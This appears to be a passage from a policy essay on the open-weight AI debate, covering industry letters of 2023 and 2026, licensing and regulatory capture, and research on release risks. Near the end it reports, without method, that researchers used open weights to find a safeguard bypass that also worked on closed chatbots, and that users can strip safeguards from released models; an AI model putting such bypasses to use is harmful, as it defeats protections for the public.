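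Surman took the same position to Congress on 8 November, when he contributed to one of the AI Insight Forums, senators' closed meetings with invited experts. He wrote in *AI Insight Forum* (Surman, 2023) that "regulation is needed", and sooner rather than later. He opposed a restrictive licensing regime because it would make a few dominant companies the gatekeepers of AI, but he said small companies and open-source developers should still be subject to oversight and binding rules. He accepted a minimum standard for responsible release for every project, which he distinguished from an effective ban based on "hypothetical future harms".

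Surman disagreed with LeCun's view that governments should regulate only the products built with AI. He gave the example of a company that fine-tunes a large AI lab's pre-trained model for people with mental health problems, then finds that the chatbot gives harmful advice. If the fault came from how the company adapted the model, the company is best placed to fix it. But some faults, such as prejudice or a tendency to invent facts, come from the original training, and the lab can do more about those. Surman therefore wanted liability spread along the whole chain. Under his scheme, Meta could have been liable for some of the harm caused by other companies' products built on Llama 2.

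Surman also wrote that powerful commercial interests were using openness as "a facade". He said regulators should not treat a small non-profit research group like a large technology company that releases models "as part of its broader business strategy". The latter description fits Meta well, though he did not name it.

Mozilla and its allies followed up with a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 25 March 2024, urging her to protect openness in AI. The signatories included Accountable Tech and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which later cited the letter in comments to the NTIA (CDT 2024). CDT's head, Alexandra Reeve Givens, had signed the joint statement the previous October.

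### Andreessen Horowitz writes to Biden

Andreessen Horowitz, often called a16z, invests in technology start-ups, many of which stood to gain from powerful models they could use for free. The firm wrote its letter in response to the order. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, LeCun and John Carmack, the programmer best known for the video game *Doom*, signed it. Ministers and civil society critics, whose signatures gave Mozilla's statement much of its authority, were not prominent in this campaign.

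The signatories objected mainly that the order defined dual-use foundation models too broadly. A company whose model met the definition would have to report to the government on matters such as training, security and safety test results. The signatories expected this reporting to burden small companies and open-source developers, who have fewer lawyers and compliance staff than Google or Microsoft.

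McNamara (2023), in *Open Source AI*, summarises the letter as an engineer who signed it. He feared that broad definitions would slow open-source development and put America's "financial and military future" at risk. He argued that open models let people find biases and weaknesses in public, while closed ones hide dangers to national cybersecurity. He also praised open source as a way to keep AI free from "the heavy hand of large capital interests", which is odd because a venture capital firm that managed tens of billions of dollars organised the letter.

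The request was modest. The signatories asked the administration to keep talking to them and to preserve a competitive market that included open source. By McNamara's account, they did not ask Biden to withdraw the order. Continued dialogue would be hard to object to, and the order provided for it through its consultation on open weights.

But the firm's leaders did not see the order as a reasonable start. In Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), Horowitz described parts of it, including its approach to open source, as "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Three months earlier, Mozilla had welcomed the consultation on open weights as the way to a sensible policy. The consultation was a request for comments, so Horowitz's criticism is stronger if he meant the reporting duties, because large companies can absorb the cost of such duties more easily.

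Martin Casado, a partner at the firm and one of the letter's organisers, argued its case at greater length on 6 December, in a statement for another of the AI Insight Forums. Bengio had written his warning about the speed of progress for the same meeting. In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, Casado (2023) treats "AI doomerism" as a danger in itself, because people who predict the end of humanity with little or no data may frighten governments into bad rules. He then argues that "prohibiting or inhibiting" open-source AI would make software less secure, give a few corporations control over what people learn about the world, and force academics who cannot afford to train large models out of the research.

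Casado's wording groups a ban with a mere inconvenience. His arguments about academics and corporate control are strong against a ban, since a university without open weights would depend entirely on terms set by OpenAI or Google. They are much weaker against the order, which required reports but left developers free to publish.

Casado also cited rivalry with China, which does not come up in the joint statement. He wrote that if licensing and "overbearing regulations" slowed American companies, the United States would fall behind in cybersecurity, intelligence and warfare, and China would shape the rules of the new technology. LeCun had made a similar argument to the Senate Intelligence Committee in September, and Mark Warner's objection about foreign governments applies to Casado's argument too.

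### The claim to have solved the black box problem

The letter to Biden also contained a false technical claim. The signatories said that recent advances had "resolved" what researchers call the black box problem, and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The problem is that anyone with a model's weights can see every number in the file, but the numbers do not show in any readable way why the model gave a particular answer or how it will behave in an untested situation.

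The sentence was important to the firm's argument. Casado compared open-source software to peer review, with thousands or even millions of people reading each line of code and looking for flaws. Programmers can find faults by reading code, but nobody can do this with billions of weights, so the comparison fails unless researchers have learned to interpret them. People can still test an open model's behaviour from outside, and researchers can experiment on its internals, but neither amounts to reading it line by line. Casado addressed this difficulty in one sentence, immediately after the comparison, saying that the AI industry had "now solved this problem", but he cited no research.

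*Lies and deception* (2024), which Garrison Lovely co-wrote, quotes the head of mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. On the firm's side, Casado later retracted the claim, and Carmack admitted that it was false and said he had not proofread the letter. According to *Lies and deception*, Casado still had it pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline months after his retraction.

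The firm made the claim to legislators as well as the president. Marc Andreessen included it in his written statement for an earlier AI Insight Forum. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists him as a speaker together with Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who later signed the joint statement, so senators heard from both campaigns that autumn. The firm also made the claim in evidence to a House of Lords committee studying large language models.

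It is fairly clear from the documents that the false sentence spread because Andreessen Horowitz reused a standard text. *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* shares whole passages with Casado's statement to the Senate, with the countries changed. Casado wrote of America's place as a "technological beacon", and the British version applies the phrase to the United Kingdom. But the passage for the Lords still begins with the claim that "America's AI leadership is crucial".

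Lovely and his co-author call the claim a lie. They were criticizing the firm's campaign against SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of very large models, and they list several other misleading statements from that campaign. The firm did not respond to their request for comment. The evidence about the black box sentence shows at least serious carelessness. Carmack's explanation suggests that he signed without checking the text, but that does not excuse every signatory. LeCun had worked on neural networks since the 1980s and was unusually well placed to notice the mistake.

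With this claim, Andreessen Horowitz misinformed a president and two legislatures about how well developers understand their models, which governments need to know when deciding whether to require tests before release. The firm could have defended open models without the claim, and much of its argument about competition holds without it.

### The coalition of July 2026

A new open letter appeared on 24 July 2026, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as a rival to the best American models. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X.

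The copy of the letter in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 organisations as signatories. Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz both signed, as did Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. Microsoft was also among the first 25, although advocates of open models in 2023 had counted it among the incumbents that licensing would protect. According to Willison (2026), Microsoft had "shepherded" the letter. Microsoft had already published a joint policy statement with Andreessen Horowitz in favour of open-source AI. In *Microsoft and A16z offer policy ideas for AI startups*, Neowin found Microsoft's position surprising even then, because of its close relationship with OpenAI.

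Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. A longer list in IT-Online has 77 names, including SpaceX, AMD and Cisco. The same article begins by placing OpenAI among the companies that were lobbying for more restrictions, even though OpenAI had joined. By early August, Willison counted 235 companies, including Amazon. Of the four incumbents from 2023, only Anthropic had not signed.

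Signing required little of these companies, because the letter does not oblige anyone to publish weights, and OpenAI and Google continued to sell mostly closed models. Forlini doubted the high-minded explanations and looked for business reasons. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Replit builds its service on other companies' models and benefits when they are cheap. OpenAI had just had to work closely with the government before it released a model, and may have feared officials who decide which models a company can offer. If she is right about OpenAI, it signed partly because it had experienced something like the licensing agency it asked the Senate for in 2023.

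AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Electronic Frontier Foundation are on neither the list of 25 nor the list of 77. The letter also offers them much less than the joint statement did. It asks the government for computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and restraint in restricting open models. It omits the earlier request to help regulators monitor large systems. Mozilla, whose president had warned the Senate about commercial interests that hide behind openness, was now one of the few non-profit organisations on a list made up mostly of companies.

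The 2026 signatories were franker, however, about the dangers of release. They wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that once released they are "beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In 2023, Mozilla's signatories had said only that open and closed technologies can both be abused. The 2026 signatories acknowledged the specific difference on which Anderljung and colleagues had based their case for caution.

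The signatories became more careful about the benefits too. The joint statement had called openness "an antidote, not a poison", but in the new letter it "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. The claim to have solved the black box problem is gone, and researchers now "examine" the behaviour of open models and look for weaknesses. Yet the signatories still wanted safeguards to answer "real and demonstrated harms". This is hard to reconcile with their admission about control, because by the time harm has been demonstrated, copies of the harmful model have already spread.

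Dario Amodei published Anthropic's answer three days later. He considered a ban on open models protectionist and ineffective, and preferred to restrict chip exports to China and require stronger safety tests for both open and closed models. But he rejected the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In a passage that Forlini quotes, he wrote that the opposite was "at least as likely". Neither Amodei in that passage nor the signatories offered data to settle the question.

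The letter appeals to American leadership throughout but does not mention China. Its discussion of distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, was still clearly relevant to the dispute with Chinese companies. Administration officials had accused those companies of copying American models, as Axios reported, and Amodei wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The signatories defended distillation as a normal part of building models and wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying. Willison thought this was the one surprising passage in the letter.

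In 2023 Casado told senators that restrictions on AI would let China overtake the United States. In 2026 his firm signed a letter that, if it succeeded, would help keep a Chinese model available to Americans. The two positions can be reconciled, but only with a different idea of leadership from Casado's. The signatories of the 2026 letter now wanted to judge leadership by how widely American factories, hospitals and schools used AI, rather than by "one frontier AI model", and a cheap Chinese model can be as useful for that purpose as an American one. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, openly welcomed the pressure that Chinese models put on prices.

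## The argument that licensing serves incumbents

The fear that licences would protect the leading AI companies goes back to the economist George Stigler, who explained in 1971 that established companies may welcome regulation because strict rules can keep out new competitors. Later scholars widened the idea of regulatory capture to include companies weakening or preventing rules. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By this definition, a licensing requirement that helps Google is capture only if industry influence led to it and its protection of the public does not outweigh its drawbacks.

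LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz used the term in Stigler's sense. They seldom explained how a licence would shut competitors out, but it could do so in several ways. Compliance may cost small companies proportionally more than large ones. The regulator may rely on the leading companies for its knowledge of AI. Officials may have so much discretion that well-connected applicants do better. The licence may also carry conditions that only a closed service can meet. Exempting small developers solves most of the cost problem but does nothing about those conditions.

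### What compliance costs a small company

Suppose firms with revenue below $100 million are exempt from licensing, and a licence costs any other firm $5 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers, whatever its size. The exemption and the figures are invented for this example.

| Annual revenue | Share taken by a $5 million cost | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |
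| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $100 million | 5% | 5% |
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the smallest firm's burden is 2,000 times the largest firm's as a share of revenue. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they have little new to pay for while competitors must catch up. In the example, the $20 billion firm would then pay almost nothing extra, while the $10 million firm would still pay half its revenue.

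The exemption removes the smallest firm's burden, but a company whose revenue grows past $100 million suddenly owes 5 per cent of it. Most of the 2023 proposals instead set the threshold by a model's capabilities or the computation used to train it, which spares start-ups that train only modest models. A start-up that trains a very large model does so with investors' money, so its revenue is a poor measure of what it can afford. An economist at a US think tank told Wei and colleagues that the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A $5 million licence would add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a run that size but 50 per cent to the cost of a $10 million run, so the economist's argument depends on a threshold high enough to exempt smaller runs.

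Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* criticizes a high threshold, arguing that licensing is especially insufficient as oversight if it covers only the most capable models, as Altman had proposed.

The exemption also does nothing for a start-up that depends on another developer's open model, because the rule still applies to that developer. Suppose the $10 million company trains no large model of its own and adapts one that a big developer gives away. The next version is above the threshold, and the regulator refuses to license it for open release. The start-up pays nothing for compliance, but it has to keep using an ageing model or buy access to a closed one. If the closed service costs an extra $2 million a year, the rule still costs the start-up 20 per cent of its revenue.

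### What happened after the GDPR

European privacy law offers a rough test of the cost argument. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce on 25 May 2018, made processing personal data more expensive and legally riskier. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) give two reasons why such a law might hurt competition. Larger firms have more resources for compliance, and business customers may prefer larger suppliers for their better products.

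Their study tracked the outside technology vendors that websites use for tasks such as advertising and audience measurement. The journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, covers more than 27,000 top websites. It reports that use of these vendors for EU residents fell by 15 per cent in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to keep the top vendors than the others, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent.

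So a rule can quickly favour large suppliers even if it requires no licence. But Johnson and colleagues also report that the overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018 and persisted only among advertising vendors, the category that regulators scrutinised most.

This gives advocates of open models a little support. A website that dropped a small vendor in May could take it back in October, while an AI company without a licence could not legally sell its model. Licensing might therefore have a more lasting effect than the GDPR did. But the GDPR applied to many small firms that licensing with a high compute threshold would not cover.

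### Expertise and discretion

A regulator needs people who understand AI models to judge whether one is dangerous. Wei and colleagues describe a large gap between what AI companies know and what officials know, which companies can widen by withholding information. One of their interviewees pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Another thought that most credible leaders on AI policy either had ties to industry or would seek a job there after working in government.

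People also move between government and industry. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums.

Andreessen Horowitz complained about the same closeness in 2024, when the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI safety board. None of the board's 22 members represented a start-up, according to a Wall Street Journal op-ed that the firm republished. This is a fair complaint about who gets heard, but the board's job was to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, and its membership does not show what advice it gave.

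A regulator can reduce its dependence on the companies it regulates. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommends compulsory reports of harmful incidents and audits by third parties under government oversight. Officials could then check what companies tell them without drastically increasing their own capacity. Auditors can also come to depend on the companies, as Wei and colleagues warn, so the auditors would need oversight.

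Officials' discretion is a separate problem and depends largely on how vague the standard is. If a law requires only that a licensed model not have "dangerous capabilities", officials can approve one model and refuse a similar one. Stanford HAI uses this phrase as an example of a definition that officials will apply inconsistently without clear guidance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists the constraints that American administrative law places on a licensing agency, and concludes that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A refused applicant could go to court, although Google can afford a long case more easily than a start-up can.

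Official discretion does not always favour the biggest companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That summer, export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, after the company disputed the seriousness of a vulnerability the White House had flagged. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports both events and calls Anthropic the world's most valuable start-up. Neither was a licensing decision, but they suggest that discretion helps companies on good terms with the government of the day.

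### Conditions that only a closed service can meet

A licence that requires a developer to monitor users or withdraw a model rules out open weights, whatever the developer's size. Meta could not have released a model with open weights under such a licence, while a small start-up with a closed service might have qualified for one.

Such conditions therefore favour closed models, and they favour incumbents only because most of the leading companies sell closed models. This argument is stronger than the one about compliance costs, since it still holds if small developers are exempt and doesn't assume bad faith by Altman or anyone else. But these conditions also have the clearest safety purpose, and a legislator who requires developers to be able to withdraw a model may simply want dangerous models withdrawn.

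The benefit to closed companies is then a side effect of the rule, and the question is whether the protection justifies it. Platformer made a similar point in an article during the Bletchley summit, denying in the subtitle that every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture. It compared the critics' position to letting anyone buy a newly invented hammer and having the police deal with people who hit others, instead of licensing every buyer. Platformer conceded that the comparison is "entirely too glib". This approach works for hammers because one attacker can do only limited damage before the police arrive. Whether it works for a particular model depends on how much damage one user could do with it.

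Some groups with no AI model to sell, and so no market share to protect, also supported licences, though they may have been wrong about the effects on competition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* set out its and the youth organisation Encode Justice's support for a tiered federal licensing regime, similar to the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, to deal with both present and future harms. The institute had earlier called for a pause on training the largest models.

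### Kapoor and Narayanan's case against licensing

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists whom Mozilla cited, published the most developed case against licensing in June 2023. Their article in AI as Normal Technology, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, treats licensing as a form of non-proliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous technology in few hands.

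They doubt that a government could enforce it. Malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so officials would have to watch data centres for large training runs. Meanwhile the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier of constant quality became 44 times cheaper. Falcon, one of the most capable open language models at the time, took 384 graphics processors and 60 days to train, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost at less than $1 million. (Their estimate assumes a low rental price. At the highest Amazon rate they give, the same run comes to about $2.3 million.)

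As training costs fall, more groups can train a model of a given power, and catching the unlicensed ones takes more surveillance and international cooperation. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a compute threshold might be more feasible, but they think it would delay the problem by a few years at most.

Someone could accept this estimate and still want the licence, if governments used those years to prepare defences. The argument also concerns a fixed level of ability, while the most advanced models have become very expensive to train. By July 2026, training one could cost billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express. A regulator that watched only the largest training runs would have few companies to monitor at any one time, but it would have to accept that almost anyone could later afford to train models that once needed a licence.

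Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that licensing would make some risks worse by concentrating the market. If thousands of applications run on the same model, one security flaw exposes all of them. If many employers screen applicants with the same tool, a person it rejects may be turned down everywhere. A few providers would decide what their chatbots may say and could sway opinion on a huge scale. Licensed companies could also dismiss critics as outsiders who know too little about AI. These risks are real, but they grow with the number of people who depend on a few models, and licensing is only one possible cause of that dependence. Kapoor and Narayanan note that GPT-3.5 already powered thousands of applications, with no licensing law in place.

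If developers can easily evade a licence, it will not do much to concentrate the market, so the two halves of the case are in some tension. Both can hold if law-abiding companies and universities would comply while hostile developers would not. That seems likely enough, but then the licence would reduce the number of people building such models, which is part of what its supporters wanted. The remaining dispute is over how much danger would come from developers who ignore the law, which Kapoor and Narayanan do not estimate.

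The advocates go too far in writing that the lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture". Under Wei and colleagues' definition, lobbying is only an attempt at capture until it produces a policy, and no such policy existed. As a remedy, the advocates proposed having a varied group of companies, academics and non-profit organisations build and evaluate the most advanced models. They accepted that open-source AI carries risks and needs guardrails, but had not yet said which ones.

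Other scholars have doubted licensing for reasons unrelated to open models. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell examine the kind of approval the US Food and Drug Administration gives medicines, where a company must run required experiments before it can get a licence. They find several reasons to think that simply copying this system would work poorly for the most advanced AI.

### What 17 interviews found about industry influence

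Most experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all, the opposite of what LeCun feared.

Kevin Wei held 17 interviews, online and anonymous, in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. He spoke to people from Congress, universities and research groups, think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation, mostly in the United States but with a few from Britain and the EU. He approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. He showed each interviewee a table of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Two of his colleagues then coded the transcripts independently. These were the channels that interviewees named most often:

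| Channel | Interviews | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding or promoting researchers in ways that favour industry |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding or selectively releasing information |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
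| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, joint events and ties to journalists |

Much of what the open-source advocates were doing counts as agenda-setting. The interviewees' examples include the claims that regulation would mean losing a race with China and that open source is "an engine of economic growth", which companies used to oppose rules for open models. Companies also promoted regulating particular uses of AI instead of the models, as LeCun had done in the Senate. According to one interviewee, industry had also tried to weaken the EU's AI Act through a broad open-source exemption and higher compute thresholds.

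Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. A think-tank executive and the economist who mentioned billion-dollar training runs were both sceptical. The executive believed that AI companies were not trying to build regulatory barriers at the time because they had not yet made a successful business of their products.

Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of regulatory capture when the accusation serves their own interests. Their examples include Andreessen Horowitz, LeCun, and the Senate hearing where Altman and IBM's Christina Montgomery testified. Legislators therefore have reason to check such accusations, but self-interested accusations can still be true.

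The study's sample was small and not random, and the table shows how often interviewees mentioned a channel, not how well it works. Wei was a fellow at RAND, whose head had called for licences, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the research. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion.

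### Who gains from openness

Besides writing letters, Andreessen Horowitz announced donations in late 2023 to candidates who shared its views on technology. One of Wei's interviewees said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Axios' *Little tech launches new policy coalition* (2025) describes the American Innovators Network, which the firm launched with Y Combinator, an investor in very young companies, to give start-ups a louder voice against the largest technology companies. In July 2026 the network signed the open letter for open weights alongside Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

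Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, wrote in The Information in 2024 that incumbents had used the Senate's AI forums to push for licensing that would largely cut out competitors. His complaint about access had some basis, since Microsoft had two seats at the first forum. But Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado had also presented the firm's case at the forums.

Even an honest campaign for open models might end up helping large companies, as Widder, Whittaker and West argue in *Open (For Business)* (2023), published a month after Llama 2. The paper divides openness into transparency, the freedom to reuse a system and the freedom to build on it. The most open projects offer all three, but hardly anyone outside the large companies can afford the computers needed to train a big model from scratch or run one for millions of users. A start-up with free weights still has to rent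 those computers, usually from a company such as Microsoft or Google.

The company that publishes a popular model also gains, both from outsiders' unpaid work and from setting the standard, as Meta hoped to do with Llama. Widder and colleagues say they wrote the paper because many of the companies that open AI was supposed to challenge were the loudest advocates of exempting open source from regulation. They conclude that openness is necessary for a level playing field but far from sufficient. They argue that open AI could concentrate the market further unless governments also check the power of large technology companies.

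This undermines the promise that open models will break up the market on their own, but it does not show that licences would do better. A start-up that rents computers from Microsoft can move its open model to another provider, while a start-up that builds on a closed model has to accept the model owner's prices and terms. Widder and colleagues took no position on whether openness is good in general. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, their 2024 follow-up in Nature, describes powerful actors on both sides, some calling open AI good for innovation and democracy and others calling it a danger to safety.

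Nvidia's copy of the 2026 industry letter contains a direct reply. Its signatories claim that open weights increase competition among cloud providers, chip makers and applications as well as among model developers. Nvidia probably expected to sell more chips, since the signatories' claim would mean that it was campaigning for more competition in its own market.

### The charge and the answer in July 2026

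Start-ups revived this argument on 22 July 2026, when the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to the Trump administration asking it not to cut American developers off from foreign open-weight models, including Chinese ones. The association has nearly 200 member companies according to most reports, or more than 200 according to The Indian Express, including Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. Its letter is about access to existing models, not licences for new ones, but the economic argument is the same. According to Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026), the association wrote that restricting access would entrench incumbents and act as a tax on intelligence. It cited a survey finding, which nobody has independently checked, that nearly half of the responding companies with links to Y Combinator ran most of their live services on open-weight models.

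Suhail Doshi, a member of the association and founder of the start-up Particle, predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies. "It's great for Anthropic," he added, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* (2026). He assumed that the survivors would have to buy from Anthropic, but they could use American open-weight models instead if good ones were available. The association listed such models as one of two requirements for American leadership, according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. The threat may also have been smaller than Doshi feared, since Herald Business cites anonymous sources who said that senior officials had not seriously considered an outright ban.

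One of the association's five principles was that American developers should stay free to publish weights unless the government showed that publication itself created a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. Licensing requires the developer to satisfy the government before release, whereas the start-ups' principle would have put the burden of proof on the government. The government could hardly meet that burden without testing the model before publication.

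Amodei answered for Anthropic on 27 July in a post on its website, writing that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal. He wanted compulsory safety tests for both open and closed models, but welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that the tests should establish whether open models are riskier and that nobody should decide this in advance.

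This answers Doshi well, since Amodei opposed the ban that was supposed to enrich his company, but it is a weaker answer to the 2023 charge that a licence could be a ban in effect. Axios reports that Anthropic has also proposed a regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that would screen advanced models before release. Amodei's post does not explain what should happen to a model that fails. If the screening tests for what a hostile user could do, a closed model may pass because its developer can block that user, while an equally capable open model fails. If this happened with every new generation, the best models would all be closed.

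Amodei accepts that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open-weight models. But he mentions early research, some of it by Anthropic, on training models in separable parts, which might make open release safer. If such methods work, capable open models could pass the same tests.

Commercial interest cannot fully explain why Anthropic refused to sign the letter or why OpenAI and Google signed it. Axios suggested that how a company makes money can help predict its view of open weights. But Anthropic sells closed models, as OpenAI and Google mostly do, and they still took opposite public positions.

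## The argument that openness makes AI safer

Open-source advocates argued in 2023 that open models are safer than closed ones. If open models were clearly more dangerous, a government might accept licences even though they help incumbents. The joint statement's signatories wrote that public scrutiny makes technology safer, LeCun told senators that outsiders could find flaws in an open model, and Casado compared open source to peer review. They all drew on the impressive record of open-source software, but a trained model differs from a program in ways that matter a great deal for safety.

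### Many eyes on code, fewer on weights

Anyone can read an open-source program's code and report a mistake or write a fix, and the maintainers can then send the corrected version to every user. Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds released this way, competes with products from far richer companies. Criminals can read the code too, but publishing it tends to help defenders more.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept all this and argue that it may not carry over to AI. Their paper appeared in September 2023, a month before the joint statement, and Markus Anderljung of *Frontier AI Regulation* was among its 22 authors. They borrow a scheme from two other researchers, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, for judging whether a publication does more for attackers or for defenders. Its main questions come out differently for programs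 and models:

| Question | Ordinary software | A highly capable AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have found the flaw anyway? | Probably, because flaws are easy to find | Less likely, because the weights help them find flaws they would otherwise miss |
| Can defenders fix it? | Usually, with a small patch that solves the problem | Often only in part, after slow and costly research |
| Does the fix reach everyone? | Often, through automatic updates | Only if each person with a copy decides to replace it |

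The second row follows from the black box problem, which Andreessen Horowitz wrongly told Biden had been solved. A volunteer who notices that a model invents court cases may still not know why. Further training may suppress the behaviour in the cases people test but not in others.

One problem with updates is that users may not want them. People install a patch for their web browser because it protects them, but a safety update to a model often removes something the user could do before. Seger and colleagues give the example of someone who makes nude art with an image generator and would rather keep the old version. People who use a model for fraud have even more reason not to update it.

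The table makes software look somewhat better than it is. Seger and colleagues themselves note that developers who build on open-source code fail to install patches more often than not. They also call their conclusion about AI tentative, because the balance will vary with the model and its use.

The advocates' most useful distinction is between simple faults and unexpected ones. A company can fix simple faults itself once somebody reports them, such as a glitch in the interface or a leak of customers' data. Unexpected abilities or weaknesses may be discovered months after release, when a user tries something new. Large numbers of outside testers help most with these, especially if they can modify the model and see how it changes, so the advocates were right about the value of scrutiny for at least this kind of fault.

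A discovery from 2023 shows how hard it is to measure how much openness improves safety. Researchers working with the weights of open models found a way to defeat safeguards that also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Seger and colleagues cite this as a danger of openness, because one company's published weights exposed the weaknesses of others. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list the same work among the research that open models made possible. Both descriptions are accurate, because the companies with closed models learned of a flaw in their products, but the public learned of it too, before anyone had a complete fix.

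### What researchers need the weights for

Much safety research can be done without downloading the model. The table follows Seger and colleagues, except for the last row, which comes from Kapoor and colleagues.

| Research | What it requires | Is a company's service enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what a model can do, including most red-teaming | Sending it requests and examining the answers | Usually |
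| Alignment, the attempt to make a model follow human wishes and values | Training the model further and studying the result | Sometimes, if the company permits enough fine-tuning and reveals enough about the model |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings | Reading and changing the numbers inside it | No, short of nearly full access |
| Tracing a prejudice to its source | The training data as well as the model | No, and published weights are not enough either |

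Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, tested it for dangerous abilities mainly by prompting it. Interpretability research has the strongest case for needing open weights. But in 2023 its methods were too immature to work on the largest models, so Seger and colleagues thought researchers would gain little from the release of the most capable ones. They also pointed out that university groups often lacked the computers to run such models.

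Kapoor and colleagues add two reasons for open weights besides the depth of access. Companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment done on them, whereas a downloaded model stays the same for as long as someone keeps the file. A company's safeguards can also block legitimate work. One group wanted to simulate behavior on social networks, including insults, which most closed models would have suppressed.

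A company that offers its model as a service also controls who may study it. It can refuse access to a critic, limit the experiments or choose an auditor known to be lenient. To address this, Seger and colleagues propose giving trusted researchers much more access than ordinary customers get, with an independent body deciding who qualifies. This would meet most of the scientific need in the first two rows of the table. But no such body had general authority over the companies in 2023, so researchers had good reason to prefer a model they could download to a promise of access.

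### Seger and colleagues' case for holding some models back

Seger and colleagues thought that open release had so far brought large net benefits and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. But they claimed that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to publish, "at least initially", because malicious people might use them to attack essential services or develop biological and chemical weapons.

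Anyone with a model's weights and some technical skill can remove its safeguards. They do not have to pay to train the model, only to run it, which is much cheaper. Seger and colleagues estimate that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while answering a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. An attacker might need only a few good answers. If a released model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer believed, the developer cannot withdraw it.

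They suggest several ways to get some of the benefits of openness without publishing the weights at the start:

- A developer can release successively larger versions through its own service and watch what people do with each. If it has to add many safeguards along the way, that is a warning against publishing the weights, because users could then remove them.
- It can let vetted researchers download the model. The leak of the first LLaMA shows the weakness of this arrangement.
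- It can pay members of the public to report dangerous behaviour. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT, offering $20,000 worth of access to its models as prizes, and received more than 1,500 entries. By its own account they revealed little that its internal testers had not already noticed.

The disappointing result of OpenAI's contest is weak evidence against outside scrutiny, because entrants could only query the model and OpenAI graded its own testers. In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages, publishing four sizes between February and November because it feared disinformation. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during that time. This may mean that the caution was unnecessary, or that it had few drawbacks. The GPT-2 case does show that a staged release can end with open weights.

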